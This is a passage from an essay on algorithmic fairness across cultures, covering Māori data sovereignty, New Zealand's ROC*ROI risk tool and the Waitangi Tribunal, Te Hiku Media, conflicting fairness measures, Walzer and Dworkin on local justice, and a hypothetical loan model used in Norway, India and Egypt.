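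The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis, 2020) brought similar ideas to AI. It came out of two workshops and 20 months of discussion among people from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific (Davidson, 2020). It collects design guidelines, essays, artworks and creative writing, so it does not represent a single Indigenous position. The guidelines define "ethical" as aligning with Indigenous perspectives, according to the P2P Foundation's *Guidelines for Indigenous-Centred AI Design*. Taken literally, this definition would make it impossible to ask whether an Indigenous perspective was mistaken, or what to do when two of them conflict. It is more useful as a statement of whom a developer should answer to.

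### Māori data sovereignty and the Treaty of Waitangi

Māori are the Indigenous people of New Zealand (Aotearoa in their language). In 1840 many of their chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. Article II of its Māori text, Te Tiriti o Waitangi, promises that Māori will keep authority over their lands, villages and *taonga*, or treasured things.

Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) bases Māori rights in data on this treaty, on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and on Māori relationships with land and water. It defines Māori data as any digital information about or from Māori people, their language, culture, resources or environments, and sets out six principles:

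| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga (authority) | Māori control their data, from its creation to its reuse |
| Whakapapa (relationships; literally, genealogy) | Records show where data came from and why someone collected it |
| Whanaungatanga (obligations) | Users answer to the communities the data came from, and balance individual rights with the group's |
| Kotahitanga (collective benefit) | Māori benefit both individually and together |
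| Manaakitanga (reciprocity) | Users obtain free, prior and informed consent, and avoid analysis that stigmatises Māori |
| Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) | Māori decide which data is open and which is restricted |

The treaty argument is that Article II protects Māori authority over taonga (treasures), and data is taonga, so Māori keep authority over it. The claim that data is taonga is easy to accept for a recording of an elder telling her tribe's history, but less obvious for a criminal record, which the state created for its own purposes. The treaty also gave rise to a duty of active protection, which requires the Crown to take positive steps to protect Māori interests. This duty can apply to a prison service's software whether or not criminal records are taonga.

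Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023) extends the six principles of Māori data sovereignty to the systems that use data. Developers would need consent from any Māori community subject to an algorithm, both to build the algorithm and to use it. People could also challenge results that affected them.

### ROC*ROI and the Waitangi Tribunal

New Zealand's Department of Corrections introduced ROC*ROI (risk of reconviction, risk of reimprisonment) for general use in 2001. The tool estimates the probability that an offender will be convicted again and sent to prison within five years. This score relies mainly on criminal history, such as age at first conviction. The original version also gave Māori a higher score for being Māori.

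Tom Hemopo, a corrections officer, objected. His superiors warned that he could face disciplinary action if he refused to attend training in the system, according to the NZ Herald. In 2002 he brought a claim on behalf of Ngāti Kahungunu, an iwi (tribe), to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates whether the Crown has breached the treaty.

By the time of the hearing in December 2004, the Department of Corrections had reduced the effect of ethnicity to zero. The department's *2.5 Findings from Reconviction/Re-imprisonment Analysis* states that removing ethnicity in an early test had lowered accuracy by 2 percent, but that with newer data the department could leave it out with no measurable loss. According to the Tribunal, ethnicity was so closely correlated with other variables that adjusting their weights could make up for its removal.

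*Māori Perspectives on Trust and Automated Decision Making* objects that when a formula gives ethnicity no weight, the other variables act as proxies for being Māori, which only makes the problem harder to audit. This worry is reasonable, but one piece of evidence the paper quotes does not support it. Hemopo reported that Māori still got higher scores when he entered identical details for everything except ethnicity. A formula that gives ethnicity no weight can't produce that result, so either the version he tested still used ethnicity or some other input differed. Proxies would raise Māori scores because Māori offenders tend to have different records, for example if the police stop them more often.

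The department drew the more reassuring conclusion that, if ethnicity adds nothing to the prediction, Māori and non-Māori with similar records get similar sentences when a court convicts them again. But this conclusion covers only sentencing. It doesn't address whether bias affected how people acquired their records, and New Zealand's police have acknowledged bias in their front-line work.

The Tribunal reported in October 2005. According to its summary in Scoop's *Offender Assessment Policies Report* (2005), it found no evidence that ROC*ROI had caused prejudice (the legal term for harm) to any Māori individual or group, and it accepted that the department had acted in good faith. But according to Johnston's *Assessing risk of re-offending*, the Tribunal held that the department's failure to consult Māori adequately about the tool was "plainly inconsistent with Treaty principles". An agency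 can therefore breach the Treaty in how it develops a tool, even if nobody can show that the tool has harmed anyone.

### Treaty questions and error rates

An auditor using ProPublica's approach to COMPAS would compare how often ROC*ROI wrongly flags Māori and non-Māori. Johnston, who led the department's research team, wrote in 2021 that the tool was very accurate for Māori, but his article gives no separate error rates. He reports that the old version badly overestimated some risks. Among people on community sentences with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, it predicted that 45 in 100 would go to prison within five years, but only about half that number did. The department corrected this using the histories of about 40,000 people. An auditor would want to know whether the overestimate was larger for Māori.

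Hemopo's claim also concerned a second tool, MaCRNs (Māori Culture-Related Needs), which staff used only on offenders who identified as Māori, so there was no second group to compare. The Tribunal could still examine whether the department had consulted Māori communities before designing the tool and had monitored its effects, and it found treaty breaches on both points.

Chouldechova's equation takes each group's rate of reoffending as given and works out what errors follow. Hemopo's next claim was that active protection requires the Crown to change those rates. The Waitangi Tribunal (2017) found the Crown in breach for failing to give priority to reducing Māori reoffending when Māori were 15 percent of the population and half of all prisoners. The department had no specific plan, target or budget for this. Equalising every error rate in ROC*ROI would not have remedied the breach.

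Error rates would still have been useful to the claimants, because better measurement might have given them proof of prejudice. The Tribunal could not tell whether MaCRNs had caused harm because nobody had a reliable way to measure its effects, and it recommended no remedy because nobody had proved prejudice. Two years later, according to the Department of Corrections' *2.4 Post-sentencing processes*, the department's own investigation concluded that the tool was not working effectively.

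*Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (2023) describes a model for identifying children at risk of abuse. Māori made up 69 percent of children scoring in the top 5 percent, but 61 percent of children known to have been maltreated by the age of two. The paper treats this gap as a sign that the model flags too many Māori children, but the model would still satisfy predictive parity if, for example, half of the flagged children in each group later came to harm. Neither figure shows whether Māori families had agreed to the model, or whether a high score would bring them help or an investigation.

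Accuracy still received more emphasis than consultation in 2021, when the department was preparing to sign a government charter on algorithms that included a commitment to embed a Māori perspective in developing them. Johnston responded mostly by saying that the tool did not use ethnicity and was accurate for Māori, though the department had also invited Māori academics to advise it. The Department of Corrections' *Long Term Insights Briefing 2026* (2026) reports that the department manages about 11,133 people in prison and 25,636 in the community. If the department still scores everyone, as Johnston described, the tool affects nearly 37,000 people.

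Māori leaders want stronger rules. In October 2025, Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of a group of iwi leaders, called for an overhaul of the charter, a public register of government algorithms and an independent body to monitor them, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025). But in February 2026 the Cabinet agreed to repeal or dilute references to treaty principles in 19 statutes, according to the Human Rights Commission's *Treaty Clause Review submission* (2026), which opposes the plan. In July, 1News' *'Prejudice': Tribunal finds reforms breach multiple Treaty principles* (2026) reported the Tribunal's finding that ministers had made this decision without meaningfully engaging with Māori and had breached the principle of active protection. The government rejected the Tribunal's call to halt the review, according to Te Ao Māori News (2026), so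 a Tribunal finding may change very little, even though it is good evidence of a breach.

### Māori speech and Te Hiku Media

Māori have had much more control over speech recognition in their own language. Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster that belongs collectively to five iwi in the far north of New Zealand. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so it decided to automate the work with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, as the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* recounts. To train the system, Māori speakers recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, reports that the system is 92 percent accurate, better than similar attempts by large technology companies.

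Te Hiku Media refused to share the recordings with companies. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), the community held that any project using Māori data must directly benefit Māori, and that Māori should carry it out themselves. The licence for Kaituhi, Te Hiku's transcription tool, leaves guardianship of each recording with whoever uploaded it. Te Hiku also forbids using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models.

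Te Hiku's refusal to hand over its recordings makes sense only if control over the Māori language, and over any income from it, matters separately from accuracy. An auditor who compared how well a foreign company's voice assistant understood Māori and English would find a large gap. If Te Hiku handed over its recordings to fix this, the company might close the gap, sell the product back to Māori speakers and decide for itself which dialects to support. Judged by error rates alone, this would be a success.

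The refusal may mean worse service for a Māori speaker who relies on a commercial assistant, and another iwi that wants to build its own model can't use Kaituhi to do so without permission. Te Hiku also accepted limits when the public broadcaster RNZ gave it access to archive recordings in 2024. The conditions ruled out financial gain and any use beyond what the two had agreed, and required a check on how well the tools handled dialects (RNZ, 2024). Other Māori-led work has followed, including a voice project at the University of Waikato described in *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'* (Eley, 2026).

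### Benefit, control and consent

An auditor can measure much of what these principles require. For consent, she can calculate what share of the communities affected by a system agreed to both its development and its use. For control, she can list the main decisions, such as what to predict, who may reuse the data and when to shut the system down, and record which ones the people's representatives can make or veto. For benefit, she can compare the income, jobs or services that a people receives with what the developer promised.

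The people concerned can also choose what counts as a benefit. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) reports that Auckland's Independent Māori Statutory Board has developed wellbeing indicators based on Māori values and uses them to hold the city council to account.

The necessary records often do not exist. Brown and colleagues report that New Zealand's universities have no internal means of tracking the Māori research data they hold. Without a list of these datasets, a university cannot calculate what share of them it collected with consent.

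None of these quantities affects the common fairness measures. Suppose that in a new intake for the training course, six of the twelve applicants in group A and four of the eight in group B would finish, and the model selects exactly those ten. Half of each group gets in, and the selection satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Now suppose that group B is an Indigenous people, and that the agency trained its model on the people's school records after their council had refused permission. The results on all four measures stay the same, because the measures use only each applicant's group, whether they would finish, and whether they were selected.

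An index that included consent would still let a system's accuracy make up for a people's refusal. Suppose a regulator weighted accuracy at 0.9 and consent at 0.1. A system with an accuracy of 0.95 and no consent would score 0.855, while a system with an accuracy of 0.80 and full consent would score 0.82. A larger weight for consent would reverse this result, but a large enough difference in accuracy could still outweigh a refusal. Under the Māori algorithmic principles, consent determines which systems an agency may use, and accuracy helps it choose among them. If the people accept none of the systems on offer, the agency should use none. An agency also cannot average consent across peoples. If four of five iwi agree, it may not treat their agreement as a consent score of 0.8 and use the fifth's data.

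### The right to refuse

Governments already refuse some systems before anyone knows how accurate they are. In 2015 New Zealand's social development minister, Anne Tolley, stopped a proposed study of a model for predicting harm to children. The Māori principles would give affected communities a similar power to refuse. In their 2025 framework, iwi leaders also ask for the ability to leave or change a system later if prejudice or stereotyping emerges.

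The main practical objection to refusing a tool is that someone must still make the decision it was meant to inform. If iwi rejected ROC*ROI, the parole board would still have to judge who was likely to reoffend, and its members' unaided judgement might be more biased than the score. Some Māori prisoners could lose places on rehabilitation programmes as a result. This is a good reason for a council to demand error rates before it decides, but a weaker reason to take the decision away from the council, since a government that adopts a bad tool can also harm people who never agreed to its use.

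### Who speaks for a people

Several bodies can claim to speak for Māori, including iwi, smaller groupings called hapū, national networks and urban organisations. The iwi leaders' data group has an agreement with the national statistics office, but a hapū may disagree with its iwi, and an iwi may disagree with the leaders' group. A developer could approach whichever body was most likely to agree.

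Brown and colleagues reply that the right authority depends on the data, and may be an iwi, a hapū or another Māori collective. *Iwi Data Sovereignty*, guidance from the iwi Te Roroa, recommends consulting the governing body, staff, hapū and families when drawing up principles. This approach works well for recordings from a single district, but is harder for a national tool such as ROC*ROI, because prisoners from many iwi share the same prisons, and some iwi might consent while others refuse.

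The same person may also speak for both the developer and the people. Peter-Lucas Jones is chief executive of Te Hiku Media and chairs the tribal body of Te Aupōuri, one of the iwi Te Hiku belongs to, according to the National Indigenous Times' *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025). This makes Te Hiku more accountable to the iwi than an outside company would be, but it also gives an auditor reason to check that other members can question the arrangement. States have comparable problems of representation, and few people think this justifies ignoring a state.

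### Members who disagree or live elsewhere

A people's decision can go against some of its own members. In its principles, Te Mana Raraunga accepts that collective Māori rights will sometimes prevail over those of individuals, but does not specify when. Gyekye's moderate communitarianism has the same gap. Suppose a woman wants to give recordings of her own voice to a foreign company and her iwi objects. Her claim seems strong if the recordings contain only her shopping lists, and weaker if they contain songs that belong to her whole family.

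The algorithmic principles give individuals some protection through a right to challenge a result and seek redress. They leave out the statement that collective rights will sometimes prevail, and require only that individual and collective rights be balanced. Someone inside the community still has to decide on that balance, and a member who has fallen out with its leaders may want an outside court to review the decision.

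Many Māori live in cities far from their iwi's land, and some do not know which iwi they belong to. An iwi that consents on their behalf may know little about their lives. Problems with the 2018 census also left iwi without good figures on their own members, and fixing this became one of the first projects under their agreement with the statistics office. One alternative to relying on iwi is Auckland's board, which represents Māori living in the city. An auditor could also ask whether consultation had reached people who belonged to no active iwi organisation, as she would check whether women had taken part.

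### Distribution or self-government

Some philosophers would say that none of this is distributive justice. King, Paki Paki and colleagues (2026) describe Māori data sovereignty as an expression of Māori rights "to be self-determining as sovereign peoples". On this understanding, the complaint against the training agency is that it had no authority to share out the places, however well it did so. Similarly, Australia would not be entitled to collect New Zealand's taxes even if it could run the tax system more fairly than New Zealand does.

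The objection is right about authority and consent, which no formula for dividing ten places can capture. It is less convincing about collective benefit. When a company profits from a language and the speakers receive nothing, the speakers can complain about the distribution as well as the lack of permission. Control can also be shared unequally, as when a ministry holds every veto and an iwi holds none.

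Self-government does not settle how a people should share goods among its members. If the council of group B ran the training course, it could choose demographic parity, admit the poorest first or follow the model's ranking. A rejected applicant could still argue, on grounds of desert or need, that the council had chosen badly.

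## Choosing between standards that conflict

A council that ran its own training course would face the same problem as the agency, because different people would get places under the different standards described so far. Even if the critics are right that the common measures are not neutral everywhere, anyone who concludes from this that an auditor should judge each society by its own standard still has to explain why a standard binds people who reject it.

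### Four rules in one table

The last row of this table counts the rejected applicants who ranked above somebody the agency admitted.

| | Top-ten rule | Minimum guarantee | Over and above | Need-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, group A | 8/12 | 7/12 | 6/12 | 4/12 |
| Selection rate, group B | 2/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 6/8 |
| Qualified applicants selected, group A | 7/8 | 7/8 | 6/8 | 2/8 |
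| Qualified applicants selected, group B | 2/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Coverage of poor applicants | 2/9 | 3/9 | 3/9 | 9/9 |
| Would complete the course | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Rejected despite a higher rank | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

No rule does best on every measure. The over-and-above rule gives the two groups equal selection rates and their qualified members equal chances. The need-first rule admits every poor applicant, but four fewer people finish. Only the top-ten rule never rejects an applicant in favour of someone with a lower rank.

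The choice of rows affects which rules look reasonable. Without the last row, the over-and-above rule would match or beat both the top-ten rule and the minimum guarantee on equality between groups, coverage and completions, so an auditor could discard those two. Someone who thinks that a high score earns an applicant a place would object to omitting the row, but Ambedkar, who thought that selection by ability partly rewards privilege, probably would not.

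The table also does not show whether the over-and-above rule or the need-first rule is better. The need-first rule admits six more poor applicants but leads to four fewer completions. If admitting one more poor applicant is worth w completions, the need-first rule is better when 6w > 4, which means w must be above two thirds, but the data do not give a value for w.

### From acceptance to justice

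A regulator who concludes that a standard is just in her country because most people there accept it is assuming that a society's shared beliefs determine what justice requires in it. The American political theorist Michael Walzer defended a version of this premise in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). In his view, nobody can say how people should share a good without knowing what it means to them. The ancient Athenians, for example, saw drama as a public need and paid for it, but did little for the poor. *Local Justice*, in the London Review of Books, explains that Walzer requires only that people see such values as their own, not that they show the values are correct for everybody.

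The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked Walzer's theory in The New York Review of Books. Americans fund some medical care through taxes and leave much of the rest to the market. Walzer inferred that they regard medicine as something people need, and that everyone should therefore have equal access to publicly funded care. Dworkin answered that Americans disagree about this, so they have no shared understanding on which a philosopher could base a conclusion.

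In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Walzer replied that people can disagree about how to interpret a tradition they share, and that some interpretations are better than others. He compared this kind of interpretation to a judge's search for the principles behind a country's laws. Dworkin answered that a judge sometimes finds two sets of principles that fit the past decisions about equally well. She must then choose the one closer to justice, so in his view she needs an idea of justice that does not come from the tradition.

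Interpreters could disagree about what a college place in India is for. One could call it a reward for ability, with exceptions for excluded castes, and another could call it a remedy for exclusion that leaves some room for ability. Walzer thought that quotas in the United States violated candidates' rights, because Americans connect office with talent. His method might support quotas in India after 75 years of reservation, but Indians still argue about them.

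### A caste order that its victims reject

Suppose 80 percent of a village accept that Dalits should farm the worst land, but the other 20 percent, the Dalits, do not. According to *Society against societies*, Walzer's method implies that nobody can criticise a caste society for failing to meet egalitarian ideals, or an egalitarian society for failing to respect caste. Dworkin also understood Walzer to mean that caste is just wherever a society's traditions accept it. Walzer called this a "very partial account" of his view and left the subject for another occasion.

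Michael Walzer's theory of justice gives Dalits some grounds for objecting to caste. He wrote that a just society is "faithful to the shared understandings of the members", and that where members disagree, it must give them ways to express the disagreement. Dalits are members of their villages, so a caste order they reject is not a shared understanding. By Walzer's standard, caste would be just only where Dalits accepted it too, which Ambedkar and his followers plainly did not.

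Kelly (2001), in *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics*, asks why a majority's understanding should bind someone who rejects it. Walzer answers that a society's morality forms its members, including their ambitions and the categories they think in. Kelly accepts much of this but denies that it justifies the morality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz. People's goals depend on social practices, since nobody can be a lawyer in a society without a legal system, but this does not make every practice good. A Dalit woman may have learned from caste what to expect from life and still have no reason to think caste is fair.

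Kelly also presents a dilemma. If the dissenter shares the majority's basic values, the dispute is about interpretation, and she can argue that the majority has misunderstood them. If she does not share them, Walzer can only tell her that other people do. Walzer thinks such radical dissent is rare, because a person who wants medical care when she is ill already accepts that need matters. Kelly replies that accepting this commits the dissenter to very little, since it does not determine how much care a society must provide, or whether it may spend money on public art while some patients go untreated.

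Even if everyone accepted a standard, that would be uncertain evidence that it is fair. Nussbaum argues in *Women and Human Development* that some preferences are a bad basis for social policy. A woman who has never known anyone like her to own land may not ask for any. The survey evidence is another reason for caution, since some people leave a division alone because they do not feel entitled to change it. But an outsider could misuse this argument to dismiss any view they dislike. The outsider's case would be stronger if people changed their minds once they could speak in private, knew of alternatives and no longer feared punishment.

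### Unequal inheritance and the duty to maintain

The Qur'an (4:11) gives a son twice the share of a daughter. If a man leaves 300 to one son and one daughter, the son gets 200 and the daughter 100. The usual defence is that men have financial duties that women do not. In classical Islamic law, a husband must maintain his wife and children and pay his wife a dower, while she may keep her own money even if she is richer. If the son spends 100 of his inheritance on his family, he and his sister each have 100 left. An auditor who compared only the two inheritances would miss what the son has to spend on his family.

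The defence depends on facts that vary between families. A son who never marries, or does not support his wife, keeps the whole 200, while his sister may be a widow who supports her own children with her 100. Muslim reformers have made this argument for about a century. The Tunisian writer Tahar Haddad argued in 1930 that the unequal shares reflected the conditions of their time and that Islam allowed for progress towards equality. Musawah, an international movement for equality in Muslim families founded in 2009, argues that laws that assume a male provider no longer achieve justice where women help to support the household. Tunisia's cabinet approved a bill in 2018 that would have made equal shares the default and let people opt out, but parliament never passed it.

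Some defenders answer that the shares are God's explicit command and that the duty of maintenance only helps to explain them. On this view, facts about who pays for the household cannot overturn the rule, so the reformers need a religious argument about how to read the verse. They can point out that the Qur'an does not always give women less. When a man leaves a son, for example, his mother and father each receive a sixth.

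Both sides are Muslims arguing from Islamic sources, so a regulator who adopted the two-to-one rule as "the Islamic standard" would be choosing a side. An auditor could still test the defence based on maintenance by comparing what brothers and sisters have left after maintenance and dower, and counting how many men pay what they owe.

### Sharing by seniority

In many societies, elders receive the first or largest share. Western employers do something similar when they lay off their newest workers first. Suppose a village gives one share of meat a year to each adult under 50 and three to each older adult. An audit by age in any one year would find that younger adults receive a third as much as older ones. But everyone who lives to 80 receives 30 shares between the ages of 20 and 50 and 90 shares afterwards, an average of two a year.

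The American philosopher Norman Daniels has argued that treating age groups differently need not treat people unequally, because everyone ages. In the village, this argument holds only for people who become elders. Someone who dies at fifty has averaged one share a year. If the village treats only men as elders, a woman who lives to eighty receives 60 shares and her brother 120. An auditor should therefore compare what people receive over their lifetimes and check who can become an elder.

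### Fixed cultures and internal critics

Haddad and Ambedkar would be hard to place in a debate between "Western" and "non-Western" values. Kelly warns that people who base justice on cultural identity tend to portray cultures as static and separate, and to overlook the conflicts within them. This can make a society's own critics look like agents of a foreign one.

The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a similar complaint about "Asian values" in the 1990s, when some Asian governments were using the phrase to resist demands for political rights. Sen's *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) traces the contrast between a free West and an unfree Asia back at least to 1776, when Thomas Paine complained that Asia had "long expelled" freedom. In a 1998 text published by Rediff, Sen said he saw hardly any such general divide between Western and non-Western intellectual history. Carnegie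 Council's *Thinking About Human Rights and Asian Values* cites Gandhi and the Chinese leader Sun Yat-sen as early defenders of democracy and political rights. According to Martin's *Asian Values, American Priorities*, Sen regards the belief that Asians care less about individual rights as a chauvinist reaction to Western claims of superiority.

In *Against Decolonisation*, the Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò (2022) accepts decolonisation in its original sense, in which a colony becomes self-governing, but rejects the demand that former colonies also give up every idea or institution with a colonial past. In his view, making this demand means treating Africans as unable to adopt foreign ideas for their own reasons. His example is jùjú, a Yorùbá style of music that uses electric guitars and accordions. He also quotes the Nigerian composer Fela Sowande, who objected to "apartheid in art",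 the expectation that musicians should keep to their traditional forms. An Indian engineer who prefers equalized odds could likewise object to the expectation that Indians should keep to traditional Indian standards of fairness.

Táíwò wants anyone who proposes to decolonise something to ask whether colonialism produced it, which kind of colonialism did so, whether people kept it by choice, and what removing its colonial elements would restore. The 0.8 threshold is a poor candidate for decolonisation, because American agencies adopted it long after India became independent, and Indian researchers have cited it for their own purposes. The good reasons to criticise it do not depend on colonial history.

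Some standards that look traditional may be products of colonial rule. Hull's *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name* (2023) praises Táíwò's insight into assumptions about culture and authority that were cultivated in the colonial era to make African countries easier to rule. A company that asked a chief for the traditional way to allocate loans could be given a rule that originated this way.

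### The decolonial approach to AI

In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) anticipated part of Táíwò's criticism. They use "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and describe several views of how to decolonise knowledge. One rejects imitation of the West in all aspects of life, which is close to what Táíwò attacks. Others involve adding neglected ideas to existing knowledge or examining whose interests science serves. Mohamed and colleagues also warn against dividing the world into "West and the rest" and against speaking for the oppressed.

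Mohamed and colleagues want AI researchers to ask whom mainstream notions of fairness protect. An auditor can answer that question without deciding whether a measure is Western. The equal opportunity measure, for example, protects qualified members of group B but not poor applicants who would drop out. Mohamed and colleagues recommend "reverse tutelage" as a remedy, in which powerful institutions learn from the people affected by their decisions. In one of their examples, users exposed the limits of a system that scored text for toxicity, and later versions had documented improvements.

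This largely answers the charge of treating cultures as fixed, because it invites people to criticise their own society as well as the developer's. It does not fully meet Táíwò's demand for specific explanations. Mohamed and colleagues report that the British firm Cambridge Analytica tried out its election tools in Kenya and Nigeria, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. They also report that the American firm Palantir tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval. Weak oversight could explain both cases. Colonial history may help to explain why oversight was weak in Kenya, but that claim needs evidence about Kenya.

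### Three children and a flute

People from the same culture can disagree about justice. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen imagines three children who each claim the same flute. One is the only child who can play it. Another is so poor that he has no toys. The third made the flute. Nobody disputes these facts. A utilitarian would probably give the flute to the child who can play it, an egalitarian to the poor child, and a libertarian to the child who made it. Sen thinks that each child has a serious argument and that impartial people could still disagree about which argument is best.

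Among the applicants for the training course, applicant 1 resembles the child who can play and applicant 20 resembles the poor child. No applicant resembles the maker, but the Māori speakers who recorded their language for Te Hiku Media do. Each child would have supporters in both India and the United States, so asking for "the Indian answer" or "the American answer" would not settle the dispute.

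### Four ways to decide

One option is to require the same measure everywhere. This makes companies and countries comparable, and prevents officials from excusing discrimination as custom. But someone must choose the measure, and each one favours some principles over others. Requiring the same principle everywhere is easier to defend than requiring the same measure. Dworkin, who believed in general principles, saw no reason to expect them to produce the same concrete results for modern Americans and ancient Babylonians. For instance, the principle that everyone should have enough will still require different poverty lines in Norway and India.

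Another option is to use the local standard. Wielinga, in *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, applies Walzer's theory by asking what good a system distributes, how people should share it, what social roles the givers and receivers have, and what rule the system actually follows. One example is software that flags people on unemployment benefits for fraud inspections. If benefits should go to those who need them, wrongly withholding them is a serious harm, so the agency should make as few wrongful flags as possible. Wielinga suggests that, of the common fairness measures, equal rates of wrongful flags come closest to this aim. But a system that wrongly flagged 40 percent of the honest people in each of two groups would satisfy that measure, so an auditor should report the rates themselves as well as the gap between groups.

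Wielinga doubts that large, diverse societies share an understanding of many goods, and says that the approach would also work with other theories of how to distribute them. So an auditor can use these questions without believing that local opinion determines what is just. The auditor may find, for example, that an agency treats training places as prizes while its applicants need them to get out of poverty.

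A third approach sets a minimum of rights and lets each society choose its own principles beyond that. Kelly defends a version of this for relations between states, in which the minimum should consist of terms that all societies could accept as reasonable, provided they want to find terms acceptable to others. It would rule out denying political representation to part of the population, or allowing a famine in a region where the government's opponents live. Kelly does not think agreement alone justifies the minimum, since governments might all agree for bad reasons.

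A sceptic could say that requiring people to want acceptable terms excludes anyone who disagrees. Kelly would reply that the terms have to be acceptable to non-liberal societies, so the floor must stay fairly low. Even a low floor rules out the village's treatment of its Dalits if that floor protects people from inferior status by birth. It would not settle the choice between the over-and-above rule and the need-first rule, since neither bars anyone from applying.

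The remaining approach is to report several measures and let the people affected choose between them. The timing of that choice needs some care. All four rules on the training course fill exactly ten places, so whenever one rule replaces another, as many applicants gain a place as lose one. Switching from the top-ten rule to the need-first rule would give places to seven applicants (12, 13, 14, 16, 17, 18 and 20) and take them from seven others (2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10). If these fourteen knew their results and all voted for their own places, they would tie, and the six applicants with nothing at stake would decide.

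The agency could avoid this by asking people before the model ranks anyone. Rawls proposed a stronger version, in which people choose principles without knowing their talents or place in society. Real applicants usually know whether they are poor and which group they belong to, so a large group could still outvote a small one.

### The Kiva workshops

Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, tried part of this last approach at Kiva, a US nonprofit. Individuals use Kiva's website to lend small sums to borrowers in 79 countries, and its software recommends loans to lenders. Nine employees from five departments took part in three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions. They discussed how to make search results and personalised emails fair, chose the three considerations that mattered most and worked out how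 each would affect borrowers, lenders and local partner organisations.

Kiva employees were concerned about how Kiva treats people and makes decisions, as well as who receives money. For example, a clear photograph of a smiling borrower may attract more lenders, which is unfair to borrowers without one. One employee worried about "playing God" if Kiva decided which loans deserved attention. Another suggested copying farmers' markets that move sellers between stalls so that everyone gets a good position at some point. None of the common fairness measures would detect a change in how respectfully Kiva presents its borrowers.

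The employees also disagreed about outcomes, and one pointed out that treating all loans alike might be unfair when the loans differ. But participants in each workshop agreed on three indicators. The most popular were lender conversion, which is roughly how many people become regular lenders, and the funding rates of loans close to their deadline or target. Nobody could turn the indicators into an overall judgement of fairness, partly because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. This suggests that people can agree on indicators to monitor before they agree on what is fair.

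The study tested only part of the procedure, because it included no borrowers or lenders. The researchers had no access to lenders' details, and consulting borrowers around the world would have raised problems of language, logistics and ethics. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes an earlier study of Kiva, based on interviews with 23 employees, that also did not involve the other groups directly. Employees plausibly argued that more regular lenders would mean more money for borrowers, but a borrower whose own loan failed might have chosen a different indicator.

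Kiva's staff also share an employer and a mission, so they probably found it easier to agree than members of hostile castes would. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues had not yet built the dashboard for displaying the indicators, so their workshops are evidence that staff can choose indicators together, but not that doing so makes lending fairer.

### One loan model in three countries

Suppose a company uses one model to approve small business loans in Norway, India and Egypt. In Egypt, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 80 of each would repay. The model favours applicants who own land, and women often own less land than their brothers because Egyptian inheritance law generally follows the Qur'anic shares. The model approves 60 of the men who would repay and 40 of the women who would.

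If the company uses the equal opportunity measure in every country, it will find this problem, because the rates are 0.75 and 0.5, a gap of 0.25. The company could make the same comparison between castes in India if it had the data. But equal approval rates would not help Muslims who believe that their religion forbids interest, because they cannot accept the contract the company offers.

It is less obvious what the local standard requires in Egypt. Walzer's theory counts against a company that argues it may lend unequally because Egyptians accept unequal inheritance, since he objects when an advantage in one area of life decides what people get in another. Brothers may inherit more because they must maintain their families, but that is no reason to refuse a loan to a sister who would repay it. A company free to choose whom it asks could also usually find a local standard that suited it.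 In India, the central bank requires commercial banks to direct a share of their lending to "weaker sections", which include Scheduled Castes, while a majority in some village might prefer to lend to nobody from those castes.

With a floor of rights, the company would refuse nobody because of sex, caste or religion in any of the three countries, and it would give reasons for refusals and allow appeals. Above the floor, its Indian branch could give priority to excluded castes, its Egyptian branch could offer contracts without interest, and its Norwegian branch could lend by predicted repayment alone. The gap between Egyptian men and women is harder to classify, because the model uses land and not sex. The company would have to decide whether the floor forbids rules with this kind of indirect effect before it could say whether its model was acceptable. American officials and states are now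 disputing the same question under the name of disparate impact.

The company could also publish several figures for each country, including estimated approval rates among people who would repay, coverage of poor applicants and the share of refusals that staff reversed on appeal. Randomly chosen panels of borrowers and rejected applicants could then decide which problems to fix first. Women and Dalits should be able to meet separately and answer in private, and a community should be able to refuse the model altogether.

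A panel might still vote to ignore the gap between men and women. A company that has adopted only this approach has to accept the vote. If it has also adopted a floor that covers indirect effects, the women can appeal to that floor, and the published figures give them the evidence they need. The head office could still use the equal opportunity measure to compare its three branches, provided it treated a large gap as a reason to investigate and did not rank the countries' fairness by that number alone.
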